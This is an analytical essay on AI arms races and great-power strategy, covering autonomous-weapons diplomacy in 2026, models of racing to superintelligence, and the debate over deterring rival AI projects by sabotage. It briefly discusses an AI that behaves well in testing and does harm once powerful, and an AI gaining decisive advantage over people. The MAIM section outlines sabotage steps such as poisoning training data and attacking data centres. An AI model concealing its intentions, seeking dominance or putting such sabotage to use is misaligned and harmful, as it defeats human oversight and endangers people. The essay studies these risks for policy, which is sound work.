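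Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", though the Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeal court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without any bad motive, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that Congress was concerned with sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

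On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, still expected the judges to agree.

Each side has a serious point about who should control a weapon. An army cannot base its plans on software whose maker may object in the middle of an operation, and voters can remove a government but not a company. But few suppliers will refuse a use if refusing risks a national security label. The scope of the disputed clause is also unsettled. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the underlying problem is disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. A model that ranks targets for an officer to approve in 20 seconds might or might not qualify.

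The clause was a fragile safeguard whatever the courts decide, because the Pentagon can buy from a rival with fewer scruples. That is roughly what Vinge predicted would happen to any state that held back. The June memorandum also forbids vendors to disable deployed models without the military's approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

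### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva on 16 November for a five-day review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the members start negotiating binding rules. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for such negotiations to begin by the end of the year. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign group, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist.

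Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so diplomats continued in informal meetings where Russia had no veto. Russia held that existing laws of war already covered these weapons. The United States preferred voluntary standards and proposed five more years of talks on them. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules.

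China has only ever supported a narrow ban. In 2018 it told the Geneva meetings that it favoured prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development. It counted a weapon as fully autonomous only if nobody could switch it off, it struck indiscriminately, and it could learn to exceed what people expected of it. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would have given up very little.

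The Geneva conference ended on 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The states in favour of firm rules softened their position in the last hours because they feared getting nothing. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. Agreeing to work on a text is some progress after more than ten years of meetings, but Russia and the United States can each still block it in 2028.

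The experts' task falls under international humanitarian law, which governs whom armies may attack and with what care. Questions about stability therefore don't fit naturally into their work, although such questions were what first made several of the people demanding a treaty worry about autonomous weapons. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot predict or control. The second ban might cover Altmann and Sauer's two swarms. But a swarm that attacked only warships and never misidentified a target could satisfy every humanitarian rule and still give both navies a strong reason to fire first.

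Pope Leo XIV and many campaigners still describe autonomous weapons as an existential question, and Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was among those protesting in Geneva. Kempkey and colleagues suggest a less direct route to disaster, in which smaller wars serve as testing grounds for military AI and probably speed up competition between the great powers. They are less sure that this would make a great-power war more likely, since some of the new weapons may favour the defence.

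Countries that want a binding treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against. Governments negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty outside the CCW after the CCW had failed to ban mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 five members that border Russia announced that they were leaving it. It still saved many civilians, because most countries stopped making and laying mines. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could also protect people, but it would do little about an arms race among the United States, Russia and China, the countries most likely to have one.

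## AI in arms-race models and great-power strategy, 2009 to 2022

While diplomats in Geneva debated whether machines should be allowed to choose whom to kill, two other groups returned to the older question of what happens when great powers compete for AI. One was a small circle of philosophers, mathematicians and futurists, mostly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute in California, who worried about superintelligence. The other was the American defence establishment, which was losing its technical lead over China and wanted it back. For several years the two groups had little contact, and they disagreed about what AI was.

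### A lead of a few months

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009), Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute addressed an argument much like Vinge's, that competition between countries would defeat any attempt to slow AI research. Its proponents often pointed to the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman looked for flaws in that comparison, and about two years later he developed his answer in an outline written with the mathematician Stuart Armstrong.

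Shulman and Armstrong did not expect drones or other AI weapons to upset the balance of power, because a country slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. They worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and all technology speeds up. Their reasoning went as follows:

1. A government runs a secret AI project, like the one that built the atomic bomb, and has advanced AI to itself for a few months or years.
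2. It uses this AI to start an intelligence explosion.
3. Its rivals are still only months behind by the calendar, but they are now many generations of technology behind.
4. A country with a lead of one generation could not safely disarm a nuclear power. A country with a lead of many generations perhaps could.

If research runs 30 times as fast as before, a six-month lead equals 15 years of progress at the old rate. Leads of six months or more are common. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union took four years to follow the United States even with spies inside the American project.

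Someone would still have to build the weapons. If that took two years, rivals would have two years to notice, steal the designs or threaten war. Shulman and Armstrong's conclusion therefore requires manufacturing to speed up along with research. Drexler's argument relied on assemblers to provide that faster manufacturing.

They saw accidents as the other big difference between AI and nuclear weapons. The Los Alamos physicists thought their test was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, so their decision to go ahead tells us little about whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a serious risk of catastrophe. Leaders might face that choice with AI, because a system could behave well during testing, while it was weak, and cause great harm once it was powerful. Everyone would share the risk but the winner would get most of the benefit, so each government would accept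 more risk than was good for the world.

Shulman and Armstrong added that the most optimistic governments would probably take the lead. Suppose the true risk of disaster is 20 per cent, and five governments estimate it at 5, 15, 20, 25 and 35 per cent. Their average estimate is correct, but if each is willing to build the AI only when it puts the risk below 10 per cent, only the government that most underestimated the risk will build it.

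They thought governments had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from nuclear arms control, but that it would be harder to enforce. AI research seemed to need only clever people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines worldwide. Other countries can punish a state that breaks a nuclear treaty, but a state that secretly built a superintelligence might be impossible to punish. Enforcement looked nearly hopeless in 2011, but it looks less so now that the strongest systems come from enormous computing centres.

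Shulman and Armstrong also suggested that whoever gained a decisive advantage from early AI might use it to enforce safety rules on everybody else, which would let the world take the next steps slowly. That prospect would also give every other government a strong reason to prevent anyone from gaining such an advantage.

### Enough to rule the world

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave the idea of an unbeatable lead its usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He had already defended the idea in his 1997 mailing-list debate. In the book, a government, a company or the AI itself could hold such an advantage.

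Bostrom thought that whether anyone would gain such an advantage depended on how the leader's head start compared with the time AI took to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the leader is six months ahead and the transition takes a week, the leader finishes long before anyone else starts. If the transition takes ten years, a six-month lead is only a twentieth of that time, and several projects will probably finish at about the same time. For transitions lasting months or a few years, he thought either outcome was possible.

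An online reading group discussed this chapter in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One participant, Joshua Fox, gave the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas as an example of a few hundred men with superior technology defeating empires of millions. Others objected that disease and local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. An AI might also find human allies, so the example is better than it first appears, though it suggests that technology alone would not have been enough.

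The AI researcher Paul Christiano was more sceptical. He calculated that if AI made a project spending $1 billion a year a thousand times as productive, it would produce the equivalent of $1 trillion, which was still less than the world's armed forces spent. Even a 10,000-fold gain would give it only a modest share of world output. He thought a government would probably seize such a firm's assets before the firm could threaten the government. Christiano agreed that a very fast and surprising change could produce a decisive advantage, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

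His numbers are much less reassuring about states than about companies, because a country with a quarter of the world's output would only have to triple it to match all the others combined.

The group also discussed why the United States had not used its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world. Bostrom thought people's dislike of risk partly explained it. One participant said a president would probably refuse an even chance of ruling the world or losing his country, but a machine that cared only about the average result might accept. This difference matters a good deal if the machine holds such an advantage, though the old restraints may still work if a government holds it.

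### A race that careless teams can win

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the argument about accidents into a mathematical model. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

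Suppose two teams with full enmity both know that A has a capability of 0.8 and B has 0.5. A would like to choose a safety level of 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.2. But B could beat that score by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, which would give it almost a 30 per cent chance of success. B would do this because letting A win is worth nothing to it.

A therefore has to cut its precautions. At a safety level of 0.3 its score is 0.5, which B could match only by taking no precautions and making disaster certain, so B has no reason to try. A wins with a 70 per cent chance of disaster, even though it was comfortably ahead and B never builds anything.

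If enmity is only 0.5, A can keep its safety level of 0.6, because B would get half of 0.6, or 0.3, from letting A win and slightly less from beating it. The risk falls to 40 per cent. In general, when every team's capability is known, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

To get average results, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a number μ. A high μ means that skill counts for more than risk-taking. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

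| Case | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The risk always rises with enmity and always falls as skill becomes more important. Extra teams usually add to the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and all five teams are unlikely to be weak at once.

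Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader that learns its rival is close behind. This is a problem for proposals to use inspectors, such as Gubrud's, because an inspector's report might prompt a team to take those risks. But the model covers only information about capability. If inspectors could check a rival's precautions, both sides would have a reason to keep their own, and the model doesn't allow for such a bargain. Armstrong and colleagues still recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and they noted that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

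These percentages depend on several assumptions, the most important of which is that somebody always builds the AI. With five hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, each team has on average a one in five chance of winning, and the winner has a one in six chance of success, so a team can expect only a thirtieth of the prize. If life without AI is worth more than that, all five would be better off if nobody built it, but the model has no option for them to agree to stop.

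It also assumes that each added bit of safety slows a team by the same amount. A contributor to *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that an AI may need some kinds of safety to work in the real world at all, which would give even a selfish team a reason to provide them. This is plausible for faults that show up early, such as a robot that keeps falling over, but less reassuring for a system that behaves well until it is powerful.

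The teams in the model are hostile to each other, but they can only work faster. They cannot attack, steal from or sabotage their rivals. The catastrophe is an accident caused by competition, whereas in Gubrud's paper two governments with perfectly obedient machines could destroy each other on purpose. The model makes the accident argument much clearer, but it has no bearing on whether a government would strike first.

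### The third offset and the plan for 2030

The American military's interest in AI grew out of concern about other countries' missiles. By 2014 China and Russia had many of the kinds of precise weapons and sensors that the United States had used to win the 1991 war against Iraq, and American planners worried that their forces could no longer fight near those countries' borders without unacceptable losses. That November Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for a new advantage, which became known as the Third Offset. The first offset was nuclear weapons, which made up for the larger Soviet armies of the 1950s. The second, from the 1970s onwards, was stealth aircraft and guided weapons.

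Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, led the effort and bet mainly on AI and autonomy. He wanted software to sort intelligence and advise commanders, and uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed ones. DARPA had promised similar systems in 1983. The Pentagon planned to spend about $18 billion on the effort over five years, much of it for other things, such as undersea systems. Work presented it as a way to strengthen deterrence without relying on nuclear weapons, but a Chinese general could reasonably have seen it as an attempt to recover the ability to attack China.

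In July 2017 the Chinese government published its own AI plan, under which China would catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan set targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan in 2020 and 1 trillion yuan in 2030. Most of it concerned the economy, but it also called for civilian AI to support military command, war games and equipment. The White House had published an AI research strategy nine months earlier, and in May 2017 a program from Google's DeepMind had beaten China's Ke Jie, the world's best Go player.

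On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He added that nobody should have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge as it shared nuclear technology. The second part attracted much less attention. Within a year, the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2018) quoted the remark alongside China's plan for 2030 in a report for policymakers. The remark is poor evidence of what Russia was doing. Zwetsloot (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, a reading list for students, described Russian investment as far below the American or Chinese level.

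American strategy documents now regularly mentioned AI. *The Future of Destruction*, from HDIAC, a Pentagon information centre, quotes the January 2018 National Defense Strategy, which listed AI and autonomy among the technologies needed to "fight and win the wars of the future".

### A bomb, an aeroplane or an engine

Officials who wanted to know what kind of thing AI was looked to history. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote the best-known comparison, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), at Harvard's Belfer Center. They thought AI might change national security as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had, and they examined how the United States had managed each:

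- Nuclear weapons were hugely destructive, expensive and hard to build, and few civilians needed the materials. Governments could therefore keep control of them.
- Aircraft were useful to everybody. In 1899 governments agreed to a temporary ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but restraint did not survive the First World War.
- Cyber tools are cheap, easy to hide and mostly in private hands, which makes controls on them hard to verify.
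- Biotechnology is also cheap and mostly civilian. Nevertheless the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and a few years later scientists accepted safety rules for genetic engineering.

The AI industry of 2017 had little in common with the nuclear weapons industry. Companies were developing AI and publishing much of their work, and the same program could have both commercial and military uses. Allen and Chan concluded that arms races are sometimes unavoidable but that governments can manage them. They wanted the United States to keep its lead, support peaceful uses and reduce the risk of catastrophe.

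The precipice model helps show when these aims conflict. A leader can put more effort into safety when its lead is large, so staying well ahead serves both the first aim and the third. If China responds by speeding up, the lead shrinks and the leader has to choose between them. The policy works best against a rival that does not react, but China had just published a plan to become the leader.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz thought it was a mistake to compare AI with weapons. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which he wrote with colleagues, describes AI as more like electricity or the combustion engine than a nuclear device or a battleship. Armies can put an engine into trucks, tanks, aircraft and generators, though it is not itself a weapon.

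No country can win a race to the combustion engine, because the race has no finishing line and rivals can buy engines. In an article the same year, Horowitz argued that how long a lead in military AI lasted would depend on where the technology came from. It would spread quickly if it came mostly from companies, but if armies needed special systems with no civilian use, the first country to build them might keep its advantage for longer.

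An army's ability to reorganise itself would then matter as much as its technology. CSET (2021), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the usual example of the German army's new way of using motor vehicles and radios between the world wars. In 1940 France had more tanks than Germany and lost in six weeks. The Stanley Center's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) finds nothing inherently more worrying about armies using AI than about armies using computers or electricity. Its concerns are about particular uses, such as autonomous weapons and nuclear operations.

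Horowitz's comparison of AI to an engine suited the AI of 2018, when the systems that armies could buy recognised images and sorted data. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, since engines also made the bombing of cities possible. It also leaves out Shulman's premise that AI could help design better AI, which no engine has done for engines. If AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, a small lead may grow instead of disappearing as rivals copy the product. Horowitz and Shulman could each be right about a different stage of AI, and a government would find it hard to tell when one stage had ended and the other had begun.

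### Advice on nuclear war

In 2018 RAND, the American research organisation where many Cold War strategists had worked, published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn. The paper drew on workshops with experts on AI and nuclear weapons, and covered the period to 2040. Some of the experts thought AI would never be good enough to matter much to nuclear strategy. Others feared that governments would trust it too soon, or that an enemy would hack or deceive it.

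Geist and Lohn worried less about computers launching missiles than about computers helping to find them. If AI could combine pictures, signals and sensor data well enough to track mobile launchers and submarines, a country might fear losing its ability to retaliate. They stressed that an enemy's belief in such a system could do as much harm as the system itself. A computer that only gave advice could also be dangerous if leaders relied on it in a crisis.

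They also described how AI could help by showing a government clearly that its rival was not preparing to attack, which would give it less reason to panic. But the same satellites and software might also be used to find targets, and a rival whose launchers can be counted every hour has no way to know which use the government intends.

The catastrophe RAND describes is close to the first step in Gubrud's argument about crises, but it doesn't require superintelligence, assemblers or an ocean full of fighting machines. That makes it more believable and easier to act on, because governments can keep people in charge of launch decisions and protect the forces they would use to retaliate.

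### The commission's answer

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Work was his deputy. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI.

The commission wanted the armed forces ready to use AI by 2025, civilian government spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because it did not expect Russia or China to obey one. But it proposed that the United States declare that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, ask Russia and China to declare the same, and hold talks with both about how AI could make a crisis worse.

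The commissioners therefore took crisis stability seriously while recommending much faster competition. They said little about superintelligence or accidents on the scale Shulman feared. For them, the main catastrophe was losing, on the battlefield or in the economy, to a government that used AI to control its people.

U.S. policy on chips soon went further than they had asked. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in some technologies. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. The restrictions were meant to slow China's military, but they also showed Chinese leaders that the United States considered AI important enough to withhold from China.

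### Arguing over the words "arms race"

By then some researchers thought that talk of an arms race was part of the problem. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University distinguished three dangers. A real race could lead to carelessness or war. The winner could gain too much power. Talk of a race could do harm even if there was none, by making governments suspicious and discouraging researchers in different countries from working together on safety. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted politicians to describe AI as a shared project.

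The precipice model can represent this worry, because what people say can change the enmity between teams. In the example of teams A and B, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 increased the risk from 40 to 70 per cent without any change in either team's technology.

Paul Scharre, who had disputed Russell's account of small killer drones, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that competition in AI was not an arms race. Political scientists use that term for rivals that rapidly build up their weapons in response to each other. American military spending on AI was less than 1 per cent of the defence budget, and AI is a general technology with mostly civilian uses. Scharre still thought that competition could be dangerous, because each side might skimp on testing for fear of falling behind, and machines might speed up fighting until people could not control it.

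Scharre was right about the budgets, but budgets are a poor guide at the start of an arms race. The American government's first grant for work on a nuclear chain reaction, in early 1940, was $6,000. By the end of the war, it had spent about $2 billion on nuclear weapons work. An observer of military spending in 1940 would have correctly concluded that there was no nuclear arms race, but that conclusion would have been out of date about two years later.

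His measure also suits a race between armies to build AI weapons better than a race to build the first AGI, little of which would appear in a defence budget. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) drew this distinction in *Beyond MAD?*, adding that companies would also compete in the second race. They thought mutual assured destruction would be too simple to prevent disaster in a world with AGI, since a hostile state might use AGI to wreck a rival's economy or shut down its power grids. They proposed that countries build AGI together, as they had built the International Space Station, but under the United Nations. The station is a hopeful precedent, but it gave none of its partners power over the others, as AGI might.

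Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013, revised until 2016) had already answered the claim that warnings could start a race. A friend had suggested to the author that people should keep quiet about the subject so that governments would not start earlier. The author took this seriously but gave several reasons for speaking. Governments already knew the idea of powerful AI from films, and they could not develop ways to check a treaty without knowing what it was for. A government that thought about the problem decades in advance would also have time to negotiate, whereas one that discovered it late might panic.

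There is a good case for explaining the danger of an AI arms race, but a weaker one for using slogans, because warnings that sound alike can support opposite policies. A minister told that "a race could lead both countries to build something neither can control" has a reason to avoid a race, while one told that "we must beat China" has a reason to try to win it. Much of the American debate from 2017 onwards sounded more like the second warning.

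### Who had read the warnings of the 1990s?

The first group had a direct link to Gubrud, through Bostrom. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks repeated the argument about nanotechnology and kept Gubrud's terms, "arms-race instability" and "crisis instability". The paper also came out of the same community as Gubrud's work. According to Bostrom, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, it expanded a talk from a Foresight Institute gathering, and the institute had also hosted the conference where Gubrud presented his work. An encyclopaedia entry, *Extinction, Human*, lists Bostrom's and Gubrud's papers together.

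Later work mostly stopped citing the early warnings about weapons. Shulman and Armstrong cited Vinge, Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom's 2002 paper, but not Drexler, Gubrud or Joy. *Racing to the Precipice* cites none of the warnings about weapons in its seven references, even though Bostrom co-wrote it. These omissions need not mean that the later writers were hiding an influence. Gubrud wrote about states attacking each other, and his paper was of little use to writers who had moved on to accidents. The essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk was an exception, since it discussed Gubrud, Treder and Altmann alongside the precipice model.

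The defence writers seem to have reached their conclusions without drawing on the early warnings. In *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, which tried to bring the two fields together, the political scientist McIntosh (2010) argued that attempts to regulate nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI would almost certainly fail because of the fear of falling behind. He also observed that neither enthusiasts for these technologies nor their critics had had much influence on published military writing. Adams and the study by Petersen and Egan were exceptions, but few people followed them up.

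Zwetsloot's reading list gives an idea of what a newcomer to the subject read in 2018. The oldest of its nine core readings is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the others include the Belfer study, Horowitz's article and Scharre's book on autonomous weapons. Its readings on theory include older work by Schelling and other Cold War strategists, from whom Gubrud had also taken his method. This shared theory may help explain why Gubrud and later writers had the same worries about submarines.

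A story from the philosopher David Chalmers, which the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, suggests that people could easily work out the basic argument themselves. Around 2010 he discussed intelligence explosions with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. Somebody asked whether the military might try to prevent one. The consensus, which matched Vinge's conclusion, was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build the AI first.

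Such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the argument comes naturally to people trained to think about rivals, and they may also share the same blind spots. The cadets, like Vinge, gave little attention to the possibility that the foreign power might be just as frightened.

The two groups eventually met, partly through Jason Matheny. He had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shulman and Armstrong cited his 2007 paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. He later directed the American intelligence agencies' research fund, which commissioned the Belfer study, and then founded CSET and served on the national commission. In 2022 he became president of RAND.

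## Superintelligence, sabotage and preventive war, 2023 to 2026

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that could write a passable essay on almost any subject, and politicians soon had to take positions on superintelligence. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, asking laboratories to pause their most powerful training runs for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

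Governments at first treated this as a shared danger. In October 2023, President Biden ordered AI developers to give the government their safety test results. In November, 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England about the catastrophic risks of the most advanced systems. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) take these events as signs that fear of losing control had begun to influence policy.

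Strategists instead concluded from the same warnings that a machine able to endanger everyone might also let its owner defeat everyone else. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

### Win first, then negotiate

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the best-known case for winning the race to superintelligence in June 2024, in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He extrapolated growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, and concluded that AGI was plausible by 2027. Companies could then run huge numbers of copies of it as AI researchers, which might make ten years of progress in one and quickly produce superintelligence. The superintelligent systems would then design weapons.

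He compared the result to the 1991 war against Iraq, in which the side with the better technology won the ground war in about a hundred hours. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles in their bases, and better interceptors could stop any remaining missiles. Gubrud had imagined nearly the same weapons in 1997, including tiny machines that would infiltrate missile bases, though he expected assemblers to build them. Gubrud had also warned against drawing lessons from the victory over Iraq.

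Unlike Gubrud, Aschenbrenner wanted one country, the United States, to win the race to superintelligence. He feared that the Chinese government would use superintelligence to make dictatorship permanent, and he thought American laboratories guarded their research so badly that it was easy to steal. He wanted them to tighten security and eventually work under government direction. He also argued that with a healthy lead, the United States could use part of it to spend extra time making superintelligence controllable, and could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

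The precipice model supports part of this, since a team with a large lead can take more precautions without falling behind. But a government that believes a year's lead means victory has a strong reason not to spend six months of it on testing.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, finds other gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. He seems to assume that China would not attack while the United States was finishing its superintelligence. He also assumes that the United States could afterwards intimidate China, or overthrow its government, without losses Americans would find unacceptable. And an American president with sole control of a superintelligence might become the permanent dictator Aschenbrenner feared.

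### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in March 2025, warned against a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence and proposed an alternative. Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction. Schmidt had chaired the national commission that urged the United States to move much faster in the competition, so his warning had some influence in Washington.

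They asked how China would view an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. If the project succeeded, the United States could dictate terms to China, but if the Americans lost control of the superintelligence, it might kill everyone. Either outcome would threaten China's survival, so Beijing could not simply wait to see what happened. Washington would reason the same way about a Chinese project.

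Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang concluded that each state would rather disable its rival's project than let it finish. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If every government knows that a bid for dominance will end in sabotage, none has much reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one. They describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

- Spies would begin by reading the developers' messages and copying their plans.
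- Insiders or hackers would then secretly spoil the training data, alter the model or make its chips fail more often, so that the finished system disappointed its owners.
- If that failed, hackers could openly delete code or attack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
- Missiles could destroy the data centre, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this would probably be unnecessary.
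- As a last resort, a state could attack many data centres at once or threaten other things that its rival values.

They argue that a government could not protect its project. No existing defence can reliably protect a large building from hypersonic missiles. Putting the data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction.

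MAIM resembles the mutual vulnerability that McNamara tried to explain to Kosygin, and governments would maintain it in similar ways. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 treaty limited missile defences. They also want each side to understand the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a war. They propose putting large data centres far from cities and opening them to inspectors, who could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site was complying, so that no secrets were revealed.

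*Superintelligence Strategy* also warns that competition could make governments reckless, because officials who think defeat is worse than death might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Even a 10 per cent risk is about 33,000 times the three-in-a-million risk that the atomic physicists would accept before their first test.

### Would anyone know when to attack?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied within a month in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). They and other critics doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI improves in small steps, most of them useful to civilians, so it is not obvious which step should trigger an attack.

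Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest drawing the line where AI systems design their successors without people, as distinct from research in which AI merely assists. This is sensible to watch for but a poor trigger for action, because the change may be gradual. If AI does half of a laboratory's research one year and nine-tenths the next, the laboratory may never cross a line that a foreign spy would notice.

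A rival also has to find out what a data centre is being used for. Satellites can photograph the building, but it looks much the same whether it is training a superintelligence or answering users' everyday questions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that espionage against most AI companies is easy, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to let inspectors in.

This reply fits poorly with their case against a moratorium. They call a treaty to halt dangerous AI work toothless because nobody could verify it. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, agrees that verification is nearly impossible, since people can hide or falsify software and data. But a state that cannot tell whether its rival is breaking a treaty will also have trouble telling whether its rival is bidding for dominance. MAIM may still be easier to operate than a treaty, because a saboteur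 can act on suspicion while a treaty body needs evidence that it can show to others. For the same reason, MAIM is also more likely to punish a state that was not bidding for dominance.

Sabotage might not work, either. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, examines this problem. The usual example of a covert attack is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme around 2010. It probably wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and carried on. An AI project would be harder to stop in one respect, because its owner can keep copies of a partly trained model elsewhere, and these could survive a missile strike that destroyed the chips.

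A small failure rate also adds up over several projects. If a state has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each rival project, and its rival starts five, the chance that at least one gets through is 41 per cent. The threat of sabotage can still deter the rival, because a government might hesitate to spend $300 billion on a project that will probably fail.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see an advantage for saboteurs: large training runs often go wrong anyway, so an attack is hard to spot. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, or nearly eight a day. But a government that expects sabotage may also mistake ordinary failures for an attack and retaliate against a country that did nothing.

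The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. In *The risks of preventive attack in the race for advanced artificial intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND thought a preventive attack unlikely. It is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over something that looks like computer research. Suppose a government gives a rival's project a 20 per cent chance of producing a decisive advantage, and thinks a missile attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it for good. The attack would cut the chance of a decisive advantage by 10 percentage points. If the government fears nuclear war and domination equally, it should attack only if the chance of starting a nuclear war is below 10 per cent.

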